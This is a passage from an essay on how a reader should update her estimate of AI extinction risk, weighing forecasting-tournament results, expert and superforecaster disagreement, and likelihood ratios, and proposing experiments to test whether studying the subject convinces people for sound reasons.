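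On each test the experts' probability was 2 to 3.5 times the superforecasters'. The tests aren't independent, since one general surprise about language models would raise all three scores, so a factor of two or three in the experts' favour is more reasonable than the roughly 17 to 1 obtained by multiplying the ratios. That factor supports the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but the sceptics in the eight-week project already expected very powerful AI this century and doubted that it would kill everyone.

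People with good forecasting records don't always give low estimates, either. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some of the best performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, including the group Samotsvety, thought AI more dangerous than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people who shared those forecasters' opinions would be more likely to notice such cases.

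Engineers and academics have careers at stake too. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose to build AI may be inclined to give low estimates of its dangers. An engineer who came to think the dangers were severe might leave the field, and surveys of engineers would then exclude her, just as surveys of a course's graduates exclude students who dropped out because they thought it was nonsense.

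Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the 0.4% and 3% estimated by the tournament's two groups. He felt obliged to move towards the forecasters' estimates, but when he read McCluskey's account of their arguments, these seemed to him the same bad ones he had heard many times before. He settled on 20–25%, the lowest figure he could bring himself to believe.

His reason for not going further is open to the usual suspicion, because anyone deep in a subject will find newcomers' objections familiar, whether or not she can answer them well. He also couldn't simply defer, as he had on ancient history, because the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', and he would still have had to choose between the two estimates.

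### What the reader can conclude

The reader can't take her two percentages directly from these studies, because all the data come from one world and nobody knows yet whether the risk is real in it. For example, 60% of the Harvard newcomers moved up, so studying the risk might have a 60% chance of convincing her, but we can't tell whether that is her chance if the risk is real or if it isn't. A survey of a million students would have the same problem.

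Suppose she found out that 60 in every 100 people exactly like her end a year of study convinced. That is how often study actually convinces such people, whether or not the risk is real, so her own chance of being convinced is 60% in either case. The likelihood ratio of her being convinced is therefore 1, and learning only that she will be one of the 60 should not change her credence.

Any evidence would come from the figure of 60 itself. She should ask whether study would convince so many people if the risk were small, which she can do without enrolling. She might still learn a great deal from reading the arguments, because she would then know why people find them convincing as well as how often.

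The results so far would not be surprising if the risk were small, since a skilled advocate would still have moved newcomers at Harvard and worried people would still have learned the vocabulary. They would not be very surprising if the risk were real, either, since people with settled opinions often resist good arguments. The sceptics' resistance after 80 hours counts slightly against the risk, because sound arguments should have had some chance of moving careful people who understood them. The concerned group's persistence counts slightly in favour, because they stayed at 20% after hearing the best objections, and AI experts had a better record than superforecasters on recent progress.

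There is no formula for this, but one could reasonably judge that the studies together multiply her odds by between a half and two, which would put her estimate between 2.6% and 9.5%.

As a rough check, she could combine the final estimates of the two groups who argued for eight weeks, which were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. The simple average is about 10%, but the larger number dominates it. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which were about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. That gives about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. Her 5% lies between the two answers, and she has no strong reason to abandon it.

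The reader shouldn't take the exact figure too seriously. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities. The reader can test herself by asking whether "one chance in twenty" feels like the same opinion as 5%.

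She still needs a credence in the risk conditional on the year convincing her. None of these studies followed someone who started at 5% through a year of reading, so she doesn't know how often such a year convinces people, and her own conversion would be some evidence of that. But people's starting opinions, their company and the speaker's skill would influence them about as much whether or not the risk is real, so she can defend a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2, but not much more. Nothing in these studies supports a ratio of 19. A ratio between 1 and 2 puts her conditional credence between 5% and 9.5%, a range that includes the 7.3% she got from her original guess of 1.5.

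These results also give her a reason to question her forecast. The sceptics hardly moved in eight weeks, and the Harvard newcomers, who rose by 12 points, had started near 50%. If she is still sure that a year of study will take her from 5% to 50%, she should ask why. Like Carlsmith in 2021, she may already find the main argument convincing but not have worked out what it implies for her own credence, in which case she should raise her estimate now. Or she may remember becoming enthusiastic about several other subjects after reading a lot about them, in which case her expectation is evidence about her own temperament rather than about AI.

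### Findings that would settle more

Better experiments could move her a long way in either direction. Researchers could recruit people who start near 5% and randomly assign them to study the same readings with teachers who believe in AI risk or with teachers who doubt it. They would also need to keep in touch with everyone who left. If both groups finished near 30%, the teachers' opinions would have mattered little, and people with her starting point would have found something in the readings that she has not yet taken into account. She would then have good reason to move most of the way to 30% at once. If one group finished at 50% and the other at 2%, she should suspect that her forecast of 50% depends on whom she expects to study with.

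Repeating the surveys in private a year later would help to distinguish belief from politeness. An increase in estimates that persisted among people who had since moved to sceptical workplaces would be better evidence of belief than one that lasted only while people were still meeting their classmates.

The missing percentage, the chance of being convinced if the conclusion is false, has to come from questions with known answers. Researchers could have the same kind of teachers prepare courses on past warnings unfamiliar to the students, half of which proved correct. Suppose the courses convinced 90% of students when the warning was correct and 10% when it wasn't. If studying AI risk works similarly, she should give the conclusion a 32% chance, assuming she will be convinced. If the courses had instead convinced 90% and 80%, she should give it only 5.6%.

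The comparison would be imperfect because no set of past warnings can include an extinction that happened. But it would measure how well this kind of study separates true alarms from false ones, which surveys about AI alone can't do.

Most of the cruxes from the eight-week project will have answers in 2030. The institute can then check which group forecast the intervening years better, though it leaves open how much a good record up to 2030 should count on a question about 2100. The answers could be especially informative about people who changed sides. If people who became more worried through study predicted the dangerous abilities of new systems better than they had before, and better than people whose views study didn't change, the reader would have evidence that study had improved their judgement on a question that both sides agreed in advance was relevant. If they did worse, a reader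 who expects to join them would have a reason to be careful about what she reads and with whom.
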